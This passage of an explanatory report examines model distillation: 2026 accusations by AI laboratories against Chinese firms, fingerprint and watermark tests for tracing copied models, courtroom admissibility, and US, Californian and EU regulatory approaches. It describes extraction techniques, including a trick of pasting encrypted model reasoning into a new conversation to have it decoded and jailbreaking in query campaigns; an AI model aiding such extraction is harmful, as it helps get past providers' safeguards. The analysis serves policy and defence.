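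The name a model gives itself also depends heavily on instructions that the user can't see. Qwen's standard system prompt, which Nief and colleagues quote, begins with the statement that the model is Qwen and was created by Alibaba Cloud. The operator of a service can put any name in the system prompt. A distiller can also easily replace "Claude" with its own model's name in the training data, so a model that gives the right name may still have been trained on Claude's answers.

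In its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as those of Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, and accused DeepSeek of doing something similar. A user who asked "Kimi" its name during that time might have been told "Claude" because Claude was answering. A tester can rule this out by downloading the suspect model's weights, if they are public, and running the model without a system prompt.

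### What the laboratories reported in 2026

The best-known accusations of distillation rest on companies' own records of who queried their models, not on any of these tests. When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026, it broke down the 16 million exchanges by laboratory, with over 13 million for MiniMax, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 150,000 for DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. It did not give a similar breakdown of the roughly 24,000 accounts. The requests focused on coding, the use of software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts, for example, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful training data.

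Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the laboratories. Its reasons included internet addresses, shared payment methods, information from other companies and metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

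Google and OpenAI made similar complaints the same month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google had counted over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in a single campaign. OpenAI sent Congress a memo about DeepSeek and, according to Just Security, accused the company's employees of writing code to access American models. Uren reports that in June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts in about six weeks.

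The September threat report gave much larger figures and named more companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

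The periods differ too much for a ranking. DeepSeek's daily rate, for instance, was about three times Moonshot's.

OpenAI published its own case on 30 September. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, and the number of users later grew to 15,000. The users wanted the model's reasoning, which OpenAI returns only in encrypted form, so they copied the encrypted text into a new conversation and asked the model to write it out in plain words. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence and told CyberScoop that it was withholding details for security reasons.

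Anthropic had described nearly the same trick three weeks earlier and also attributed it to Moonshot. This somewhat supports OpenAI's claim, though less than it would if the companies did not share information about such campaigns.

The US government added its own accusations that September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory accuses six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January of that year. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the discrepancy, but not the dates the advisory gives.

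On 9 September, China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quote a similar reply to the June accusation from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributed the accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety". Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper when the article appeared.

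The ministry is right that the technique is neutral, but this doesn't address the complaint about false accounts. Its factual objection is harder to assess because outsiders can't examine the records.

### From a query to a trained model

If the records are accurate, they prove that somebody sent the queries and may show who, but they don't usually show what happened to the answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* cautiously describes the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation".

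A laboratory may have uses for a rival's answers besides training, such as comparing the rival's model with its own or getting help with coding. Anthropic reports that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure, and that Zhipu used Claude to grade another American model's replies. Some of Moonshot's traffic came from customers whose requests it forwarded, and Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges. The number of exchanges is therefore an upper limit on how many a laboratory used for training, and the real number may be much lower.

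Some queries are strong evidence of their purpose. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning between tags before answering. A program can easily extract the tagged text and turn it into training examples, and an ordinary customer would have little reason to ask for it millions of times. Anthropic also states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It may well have good evidence, but its report doesn't explain how the company knows this or include any test of the Qwen models.

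The records can come closer to proving training if the distiller also uses the model to write code. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then start and monitor the training runs. In that case, the conversations could contain the training code and progress reports on the runs.

The records can also fail to identify who trained on a model's answers, as SenseTime's case shows. SenseTime bought some of its training data from outside vendors, who had collected Claude conversations from users of other companies' apps and routing services. In Anthropic's records, those conversations would look like ordinary use by somebody else. E's case is the same, so T's owner could search its records for E's developer and find nothing.

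Proving that a model was trained on another model's answers would not prove that the training helped. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved models with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes it plausible that the accused companies gained a lot, but it doesn't measure any company's gain. Measuring it would require training the same base model again without T's answers and comparing the results. Only D's developer has everything needed for that experiment, and it has no reason to publish an unfavourable result.

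T's owner could close part of the gap by combining its records with fingerprints. It could give each suspicious group of accounts its own secret key and later test D for every key. If D used words from one group's green lists more often than chance would predict, the owner would have evidence that answers sent to those accounts had reached D's training data. With 1,000 keys, about ten would give p-values below 0.01 by chance, so the owner would need a much stricter threshold. Neither of Anthropic's two reports describes such a test. The test would also work with E if the owner had suspected the reseller's accounts in time to mark the answers they received.

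## Would a technical match prove copying in court?

Rural Telephone Service, a phone company in Kansas, put made-up entries in its directory to catch anyone who copied it. Feist Publications produced a rival directory for a wider area and asked for a licence to use Rural's listings. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, and four of those were the made-up ones.

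The trap exposed Feist's copying, but Rural still lost. In the Supreme Court's 1991 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice O'Connor had no doubt that Feist had copied Rural's listings. She wrote, "Not all copying, however, is copyright infringement." Rural also had to show that Feist had taken something original, and an alphabetical list of names, towns and phone numbers was not original.

A fingerprint or watermark serves the same purpose as Rural's made-up entries. If D uses the words on T's secret green lists unusually often, T's owner has good evidence that D learned from T's answers. That would help to prove copying in fact, but it wouldn't show that the answers contained anything copyright protects.

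The lyrics website Genius said it had caught Google displaying its transcriptions by means of a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued Google and the lyrics supplier LyricFind for unfair competition and, as Loeb & Loeb's *ML Genius Holdings, LLC v. Google LLC* (2022) explains, for breaking its terms of use. The federal appeals court in New York held that the Copyright Act preempted both claims. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Escape From Genius Lyrics Copying Suit Affirmed* (2022) reports that the court found nothing that distinguished them from copyright claims. This is a bad precedent for T's owner, unless a court accepts that a ban on building competing models is different.

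Getty did better with a visible watermark, because trade mark law protected the mark itself. Sookman (2025) reports in *Trademark Infringement and AI* that Getty used technical and expert evidence to prove that some versions of Stable Diffusion had generated images with Getty's watermarks for real users. Getty won part of its trade mark claim. But according to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case*, the judge made no finding on how many of Getty's works Stability had used in training, for lack of evidence.

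### Where the tests and the law disagree

The legal entries below are predictions, and they assume that the owner can prove the facts.

| Suspect | Behaves like T? | Weights related? | Test that could detect it | US copyright | US trade secret | Contract | Chinese competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stolen file | Identically | Yes | Direct comparison of weights | Disputed | Strong | Only if the thief had agreed to terms | Strong |
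| B: A after fine-tuning | Largely | Yes | Lineage test on weights or answers | Disputed | Strong | As for A | Strong |
| C: A with units reordered | Identically | Yes | Lineage test that allows for reordering | Disputed | Strong | As for A | Strong |
| D: trained on T's answers | Partly | No | Watermark in the answers | Weak | Uncertain | Strong | Untested |
| E: trained on T's answers from a third party | Partly | No | Watermark in the answers | Weak | Weak | Weak | Untested |
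| F: independent | Similar scores | No | None, though some tests may flag it by mistake | None | None | None | None |

For A, B and C, a lineage test can show almost conclusively where the weights came from, but the copyright claim could still fail because the weights have no human author. The same evidence would be very useful in a trade secret case, where the owner has to show that the defendant has the secret.

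A lineage test would clear both D and E, while a watermark test could implicate both. Neither result would help a court decide the contract claim, which depends on who accepted T's terms. The owner needs account records to show that.

In China, a ruling on speech recordings suggests that competition law might cover D and perhaps E. The case appears in *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of model cases from the Beijing Communist Party committee's rule-of-law office. A company had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech, and a rival offered 200 hours of it for download. The courts held that the recordings were not an original compilation, and that the 200 hours were not secret because the company had already released them under an open licence. They still found unfair competition, and treated compliance with the licence as an important measure of business ethics in the data trade.

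T's answers are in much the same position, since they mostly have no copyright owner, aren't secret and come with terms of use. But the rival in that case distributed the recordings themselves, while D's developer distributes only a model trained on the answers.

### How much is a match worth?

A p-value of 0.01 means that an unrelated model would produce a match at least this strong once in 100 tests. It doesn't mean the suspect model has a 1% chance of being unrelated, because that chance also depends on how likely the model was to be a copy before the test.

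Suppose T's owner tests 1,000 models, five of which descend from T. The test detects 99% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models. It would produce about five true matches and, from the other 995 models, about ten false ones, so only about a third of the matches would be correct. Zhang and colleagues measured an 87.8% detection rate for Stemma, also at a 1% false alarm rate. At that detection rate, 31% of the matches would be correct.

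Evidence of access can change this completely. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of this evidence if the model descends from T}}{\text{chance of this evidence if it does not}}$$

For the match, the fraction is 0.99/0.01, or 99. Suppose T's server logs also show that somebody copied the weights to a computer rented by the suspect's developer. Suppose too that such a record is 50 times as likely for a real descendant as for any other model.

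| Evidence | Odds that the model descends from T | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| Log only | About 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Match only | About 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Both | About 25 to 1 | 96% |

Neither piece of evidence is convincing alone, but together they make a strong case. The multiplication is valid only if the two are unlikely to mislead for the same reason. For example, hiring T's former engineers would make a developer look suspicious, and it might also make the developer's model resemble T because the engineers used the same training methods.

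The best weight tests largely avoid false matches, because their p-values are small enough to rule out coincidence even among millions of models. A sensible owner would therefore use a query test to decide which models to investigate, then try to get the weights compared. But in the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, even a tiny p-value is strong evidence only that the suspect model isn't independent of the source's training run. It doesn't show who took the source model or whether they had permission.

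Public accusations of distillation usually come without a technical match. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said the US government had information that Moonshot had developed Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the model's performance and attributed it to original improvements in the architecture, according to DW (2026). Those improvements could be real even if Kratsios was right, because a developer can train a new architecture on another model's answers. A positive watermark test, using a key Anthropic had fixed in advance, would be much better evidence of whether Moonshot distilled Claude than either statement.

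### Would a judge admit the test?

In a US federal court, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires the side offering the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably.

Much of this comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug taken during pregnancy had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would require judges to become "amateur scientists", as the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) recounts.

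Error rates would matter a great deal in a comparison of two models. Such a comparison fits well with what the official note to the 2023 version of Rule 702 calls "feature comparison evidence", meaning evidence that two items share a set of features. Under the note, judges should get an estimate of the error rate where possible and stop experts from claiming more than their method supports.

Stemma has a published error rate, but it is only approximate because the benchmark had just 770 pairs of models, so a false alarm rate of 1% means at most seven false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the suspect's provider did not know the test questions, which a defendant could dispute. The prompt injection method would be harder to defend, because a rival team found that it did little better than guessing, although its inventors had reported good results.

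When *Daubert* went back to the federal appeals court for California, it asked whether the experts had done their research independently or only to testify. The National Academies manual explains that this concern applied to research on whether the drug could cause this kind of injury in general. Nobody can study a particular patient's injury before it happens. By the same logic, researchers should have tested a fingerprinting method on other models before the dispute, but an expert may apply it to the suspect model afterwards.

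The expert should choose the test before seeing how the suspect model performs on it. Suppose an expert runs 20 independent tests, each with a 1% false alarm rate, and reports only the one that gives a match. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Choosing the questions or the passing score afterwards also makes a false match more likely. The expert can avoid this problem by writing down the test, the passing score and the comparison models in advance, and by disclosing every test they run.

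Judges also ask whether an expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations. The main one for a lineage test is that both models descend from a common ancestor, and the main one for a watermark test is that the developer picked up T's answers from public web pages.

Courts admit most expert evidence, and the other side then challenges it in cross-examination. The notes to Rule 702 call exclusion "the exception rather than the rule", although the 2023 note adds that many courts had been too lenient. In August 2026, authors suing in San Francisco over AI training were defending an expert who had used one language model to test whether another had memorised their works. They argued that the standard for admission was low and that he easily met it, according to Mealey's *Authors* (2026).

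### The comparison in Beijing

The Douyin case shows how a court may use a technical match. The Beijing collection removes the companies' names but adds details about the evidence. Experts compared the cartoons the two models produced, including their flaws, and then the models' structure, convolutional data, resolution and activation functions (the fixed functions that each unit applies to its sum). Like Rural's made-up listings, the shared flaws suggest copying, because two teams trying to draw attractive cartoons might arrive at similar styles but would have little reason to make the same mistakes.

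The court relied on more than the match. Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's effect, which came out seven weeks before Yiruike's. Yiruike said an outside company had developed its model independently, but it couldn't prove this. The court awarded Douyin 1.6 million yuan, including costs, out of more than 5 million claimed.

The collection's account gives no error rate and mentions no comparison with unrelated models. A US judge would probably want both, although they matter less if the weights themselves match. The account also warns against applying competition law too broadly and treats "reasonable similarity" from public research or legitimate improvements as lawful, which would protect F.

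### Getting hold of the weights

An owner usually has to sue before it can see a suspect's private weights, and it needs some evidence before it can sue. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes this problem in xAI's suit against OpenAI. Tracing a secret's influence on a finished model would take forensic access that a plaintiff cannot get before discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence.

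In March 2026 Judge Lin refused to pause the case for six months so that xAI could investigate, and said xAI should have done that before filing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). In June she dismissed the suit again, this time without letting xAI amend it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. Query tests could be valuable here because an owner can run them before filing. A test that is right a third of the time proves little at trial, but with some evidence of access it might be enough to get the case to discovery.

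The court might still refuse to order disclosure. In an antitrust case, Judge Hal R. Ray Jr. declined in January 2026 to make OpenAI give X and xAI its source code. He found the code irrelevant to the antitrust claims and the request disproportionate to the needs of the case, according to 9to5Mac. He added that a party seeking such sensitive material must first try to get the information in other ways. In a case about stolen weights, the suspect's weights would be relevant, so the parties would mostly argue about proportionality and confidentiality.

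Both companies would want to keep their weights from each other. The simplest solution is for a neutral expert to compare the two files on a secure computer and report only the results. Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin suggested borrowing discovery controls from patent litigation, where outside experts often inspect source code on a computer with no internet connection. The expert would also need to check that the file the defendant hands over is the model it runs, for example by comparing the file's answers with ones the owner collected before suing.

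Weights would be much less useful against D, so T's owner should instead ask for D's training data and the records of how the developer collected it. If T's answers are in that data, the owner hardly needs a statistical test.

### Secret fingerprints and missing models

Many fingerprints work only while they are secret. If D's developer learns T's trigger or test questions, it can train D to respond differently. But a defendant needs to examine the evidence against it, and other researchers can't check a test they aren't allowed to see. For these reasons, Kuditipudi and colleagues require a good test to work even when everyone knows how it was done. They therefore reject tests that depend on a private set of texts. They also reject planted strings, because the owner has to change the model to plant them.

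An owner can reduce the problem by running the trigger through a hash function and publishing the output before releasing the model. The output doesn't reveal the trigger. The owner can later show the trigger to the court, and anyone who sees it can check that it produces the published output. This proves that the owner did not invent the trigger after seeing the suspect model. The court can limit who sees the trigger so that the owner can use it again.

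If the defendant never produces its model, the result depends on the country. In the United States the owner normally has to prove its case, and the defendant doesn't have to prove that it developed its model independently. But if the defendant disobeys an order to hand over its weights, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved. If the defendant has deleted the weights, the judge generally has to find that it meant to keep them from the owner before telling the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the defendant.

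Chinese courts put more pressure on defendants, as the Douyin case shows. In another case in the Beijing collection, a company had copied some 50,000 short videos from a rival's app. The court set damages at 5 million yuan, citing among its reasons the company's refusal to hand over its viewing and revenue figures. F's developer could lose if its model happened to resemble T and the developer had thrown away its training records.

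## How do regulators decide that one model derives from another?

Regulators need a rule they can apply to many companies at once, whereas a lawsuit can take years to establish how one model came from another. Governments have tried three kinds of rule. A US bill from April 2026 bases the decision on how a developer obtained the teacher model's answers. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 based it on whether the new model began as a copy of the old one's weights. EU guidelines from 2025 base it on how much computing power went into changing a model.

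| Suspect | Conduct (US bill) | Descent (California's vetoed bill) | Computing power (EU guidelines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: stolen from T, then fine-tuned | Apparently not an attack if nobody queried T | A derivative of T | Brings new duties only if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing power used to train T |
| D: trained on T's answers | An attack, if D's developer is foreign and broke T's terms | Not a derivative of T | Compared with D's base model, not with T |
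| E: trained on T's answers from a third party | Probably not an attack by E's developer, though the government could punish the reseller | Not a derivative of T | As for D |

None of these rules requires anyone to measure how alike the two models are.

### Conduct: the model theft bill

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), also known as H.R. 8283, on 15 April. The bill is aimed at the "model extraction attack", which it defines as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

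- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

Meeting one condition is enough, so a developer that opened a single account in its own name could still carry out an attack by breaking the terms.

The bill protects only models whose owner is American and keeps the weights private. A contractual right to control access is enough, so the owner doesn't need copyright in the weights. The attacker must be foreign, so the bill would not apply to xAI, which Musk admitted had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

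Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from the circumstances. The bill lists the volume, pattern and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any correlation with the development of another model. Anthropic relied on much the same clues in its accusations.

These clues can lead an official to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a Chinese software company uses a reseller to get around T's ban on customers in China, and its programmers send T a million coding questions in the three months before the company releases its own coding model. The programmers may only have wanted help with their work. But the company evaded a geographic restriction, and the volume, subject and timing of the questions suggest training. An official could find that an attack took place without any evidence that the company trained on T's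 answers. A company that follows T's terms is safe even if its queries look suspicious, because the bill excludes training that the owner permits.

The definition does not concern the resulting model. The queries would still be an attack if D turned out worse than its base model or its developer abandoned it halfway. F's developer would have done nothing wrong even if F matched T on every question.

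The definition's three conditions apply to "querying", so a thief who copied T's weights file without querying T would apparently not have carried out a model extraction attack. The bill's opening statement mentions the acquisition of weights, but only "through model extraction attacks". B would therefore fall outside the bill even though it is much closer to T than D is. This gap may not matter much in practice, since trade secret law is strongest against stolen weights.

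E's developer never queried T either, so it probably did not carry out an attack unless it told the reseller what to ask. The reseller falls into a separate category, the "fraudulent account network provider", which is a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts so that companies in countries such as China can use models despite the owner's location restrictions. (The bill exempts services that only help people in those countries reach the internet for free expression.) But if the reseller's customers were ordinary people asking ordinary questions, nobody was planning to train a model at the time. Selling the logs to E's developer later doesn't obviously make those questions an attack.

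### The list and the sanctions

If the bill became law as introduced, the State Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out attacks or supplied the accounts. It would publish the names of the attackers and anyone who had directed an attack in an AI Model Extraction Attackers List on its website.

Attackers could face two kinds of penalty. A committee of officials would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. The committee could add their affiliates too, if the ownership link was 50% or more. The president could also freeze an attacker's property in the United States and ban Americans from dealing with it.

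The bill's literal text would require the vote only for attacks that took place after the first assessment. A company that stopped by then would avoid the vote, but it could still appear on the public list, and the president could still impose sanctions. The limit to later attacks may be a drafting accident, but it would give companies a reason to stop.

None of these measures would declare D a copy or order its developer to delete it, but sanctions could still affect people who use D. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article supporting the bill, acknowledges that a ban on dealings would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Such a firm might have downloaded D without knowing that T existed.

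### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 on 22 April. The vote was 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

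In June Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. His text kept the definition of an attack but moved the assessment and the public list from the State Department to the Commerce Department (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill in July (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). By mid-October only a committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The model theft bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

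The White House has also relied on conduct. On 23 April, the day after the committee vote, Kratsios sent federal departments a memorandum called NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it described industrial-scale campaigns that used proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, work with them on defences and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The memorandum named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

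Kratsios conceded in the memorandum that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. That would help the accused companies under a similarity test. But he was accusing them of taking American work by deception, and that accusation does not depend on how good the resulting models are.

In October, US Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. Its engineers would probably do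 this more carefully than Congress.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight model company on the Entity List over distillation. The Commerce Department can add companies to the list without waiting for Huizenga's bill.

### Should a company's terms decide what counts as an attack?

The main objection to the bill is that it would let private companies write part of the law. Maldonado points out in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that terms of service differ between companies, change often and forbid many things that pose little or no security risk. She supports the bill but would limit it to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

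Suppose T's terms forbid all training on its answers, while a rival's terms allow it. A graduate student in France who trained a small spam filter on a few thousand of T's answers would have carried out a model extraction attack under the bill. Training the same filter on the rival's answers would not be an attack. The bill applies to attackers from any foreign country, so the student could in principle end up on the public list. An official seems unlikely to pursue this case, but T's owner could change whether such training counts as an attack by editing its terms.

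Maldonado also worries about the evidence. The government would probably rely on what AI companies told it, and the bill forbids it to publish their confidential information without permission. A listed company might never learn why it was listed, and the bill as introduced has no procedure for contesting a listing. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence in each case, and she wants explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development.

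A summary would be more convincing if it included a technical test, but the bill only requires officials to examine the strengths and weaknesses of ways to detect attacks. If T's owner had marked T's answers with a secret key chosen in advance, the government could test D for that key and publish the result without revealing customer records or intelligence sources.

Supporters of the bill can point out that the use of false accounts is easier to prove than what a student model learned, and that most private claims work poorly against a distiller in China, who may have no assets that a US court can reach. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the bill would close a loophole in US controls on AI chips, because a Chinese company short of chips can distil an American model instead of training its own from scratch.

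Just Security considers the assessment useful in itself because the public debate has relied on the companies' own accusations. An official report to Congress could at least apply one method to every case. The article also defends making sanctions optional, because the president could offer to withhold them if a laboratory stopped.

These are good reasons to regulate conduct, but they mostly support the conditions on false credentials and evaded restrictions. If a developer in a permitted country used its real name and broke only the terms, T's owner has an ordinary contract claim. Dropping the third condition would leave that dispute to the courts and still cover the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described.

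### Descent: California's vetoed bill

SB 1047 was a California safety bill for very expensive models. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the models from causing mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Since other people can change a model after its release, the bill also covered any "covered model derivative", which could take four forms:

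- an unmodified copy of the model
- a copy that someone had changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

Fine-tuning that exceeded that limit and cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model, and responsibility passed to whoever had done the fine-tuning.

All four forms start with a copy of the weights. A, B and C would therefore have been derivatives of T if T was large enough, and a lineage test could have shown this. D and E would not have been derivatives of T, however similar they were to it, though they could have been derivatives of their own base models.

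Under the bill, calling B a derivative of T would have given T's owner duties but no rights over B. The developer of the original model had to take reasonable care over its derivatives too. Developers also had to be able to shut models down, but only the copies they controlled, so this requirement did not cover a stolen copy. A developer accused of releasing a dangerous model might therefore have benefited if the model turned out to be only a distilled student.

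The word "copy" would have been hard to apply to cases between B and D. Meta, for example, initialized Llama 3.2 3B with some of the layers of a larger model. If a developer took half of T's layers and trained the rest from scratch, a court would have had to decide whether the result was a modified copy of T or a new model containing parts of it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it regulated the largest models, while smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This objection applies to distillation, because D could acquire one of T's dangerous skills without containing any of T's weights.

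### Export controls on weights

Export controls also apply to the weights. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most countries, unless the weights were already public. The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, days before companies had to comply.

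Under that rule, exporting T would have needed a licence if its training passed the limit. Exporting B would then have needed one too, because fine-tuning adds to the total. D's developer would not have needed a licence. If it was in China, it received text from T's servers and trained D there, so no weights left the United States. A control on weights therefore does little to prevent distillation unless the government also controls who can use the API.

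In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed a similar control, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. A foreign company could therefore apparently query a restricted Chinese model and train a student model on its answers without anyone exporting the original.

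### Computing power: the EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only what it changed.

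A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed number instead. This is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ for one that the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

The guidelines count the computing power used for training and for generating synthetic training data. This includes data the developer later discards, but not publicly accessible synthetic data. So when a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, the computing power used to generate those answers can count towards the student's total.

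Suppose D's base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose also that T uses 200 billion weights for each token. D's developer then collects 16 million answers from T, about as many exchanges as Anthropic reported in February. The answers average 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 32 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and generating text takes about two.

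| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| The one-third threshold | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Generating T's answers | 2 × 200 billion × 32 billion | 1.28 × 10²² |
| Training D on the answers | 6 × 8 billion × 32 billion | 0.15 × 10²² |
| Total for D | | 1.43 × 10²² |

D's total is 2% of its base model's and 6% of the threshold. Its developer would need about 270 million answers of this length to become a provider under the rule. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would reach 56% of the threshold.

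T's own computing makes up almost nine-tenths of D's total. D's developer could only guess at that part, because T's owner doesn't publish how many weights T has. E's total would be the same if its developer bought these answers from a reseller. If E's developer found them on a public website, it could leave out the computing used to generate them, and E's total would fall to 0.2% of the base model's.

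On a natural reading, the count includes the compute used to write the answers but not the compute used to train T, the model that wrote them. If it included T's training, at 10²⁶ operations for example, D would be at more than 400 times the threshold. The guidelines also compare D with its base model, because D's developer changed that model's weights. T enters the comparison only as a source of data.

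B's developer would pass the threshold only by using more than a third of T's training compute for fine-tuning, which a thief has little reason to do. The rule suits a lawful supply chain, in which the original provider has already documented the model and passed the information on, but nobody would do this for stolen weights.

The threshold is easier to apply than a similarity test because developers usually know how much computing they have paid for, but it is a poor guide to where a model came from. The further training that separates Llemma from the Llama 2 model of the same size took about 37% as much computing as the original training. If one company had done all of that further training, it would have counted as a provider under the guidelines, even though lineage tests still link Llemma to Llama 2. But the training took place in stages, so each developer could have used less than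 a third of the computing that went into the model it started from.

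## Would controlling copies slow the spread of frontier capabilities?

If T's owner could stop all distillation tomorrow, D's developer would lose a cheap source of training data, while F's developer would carry on as before. The length of any delay would depend on what a student model learns from its teacher and how soon somebody else would release a model with the same abilities. Distillation can transfer a chosen skill well but is much less reliable at transferring everything a frontier model can do. Control would therefore probably delay some developers without stopping the spread.

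### How much does a student learn?

In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller open models, using 800,000 samples that R1 had generated. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares one of these smaller models with another built on the same base, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, but trained by reinforcement learning. Over more than 10,000 training steps, that model attempted problems and a program rewarded its correct answers.

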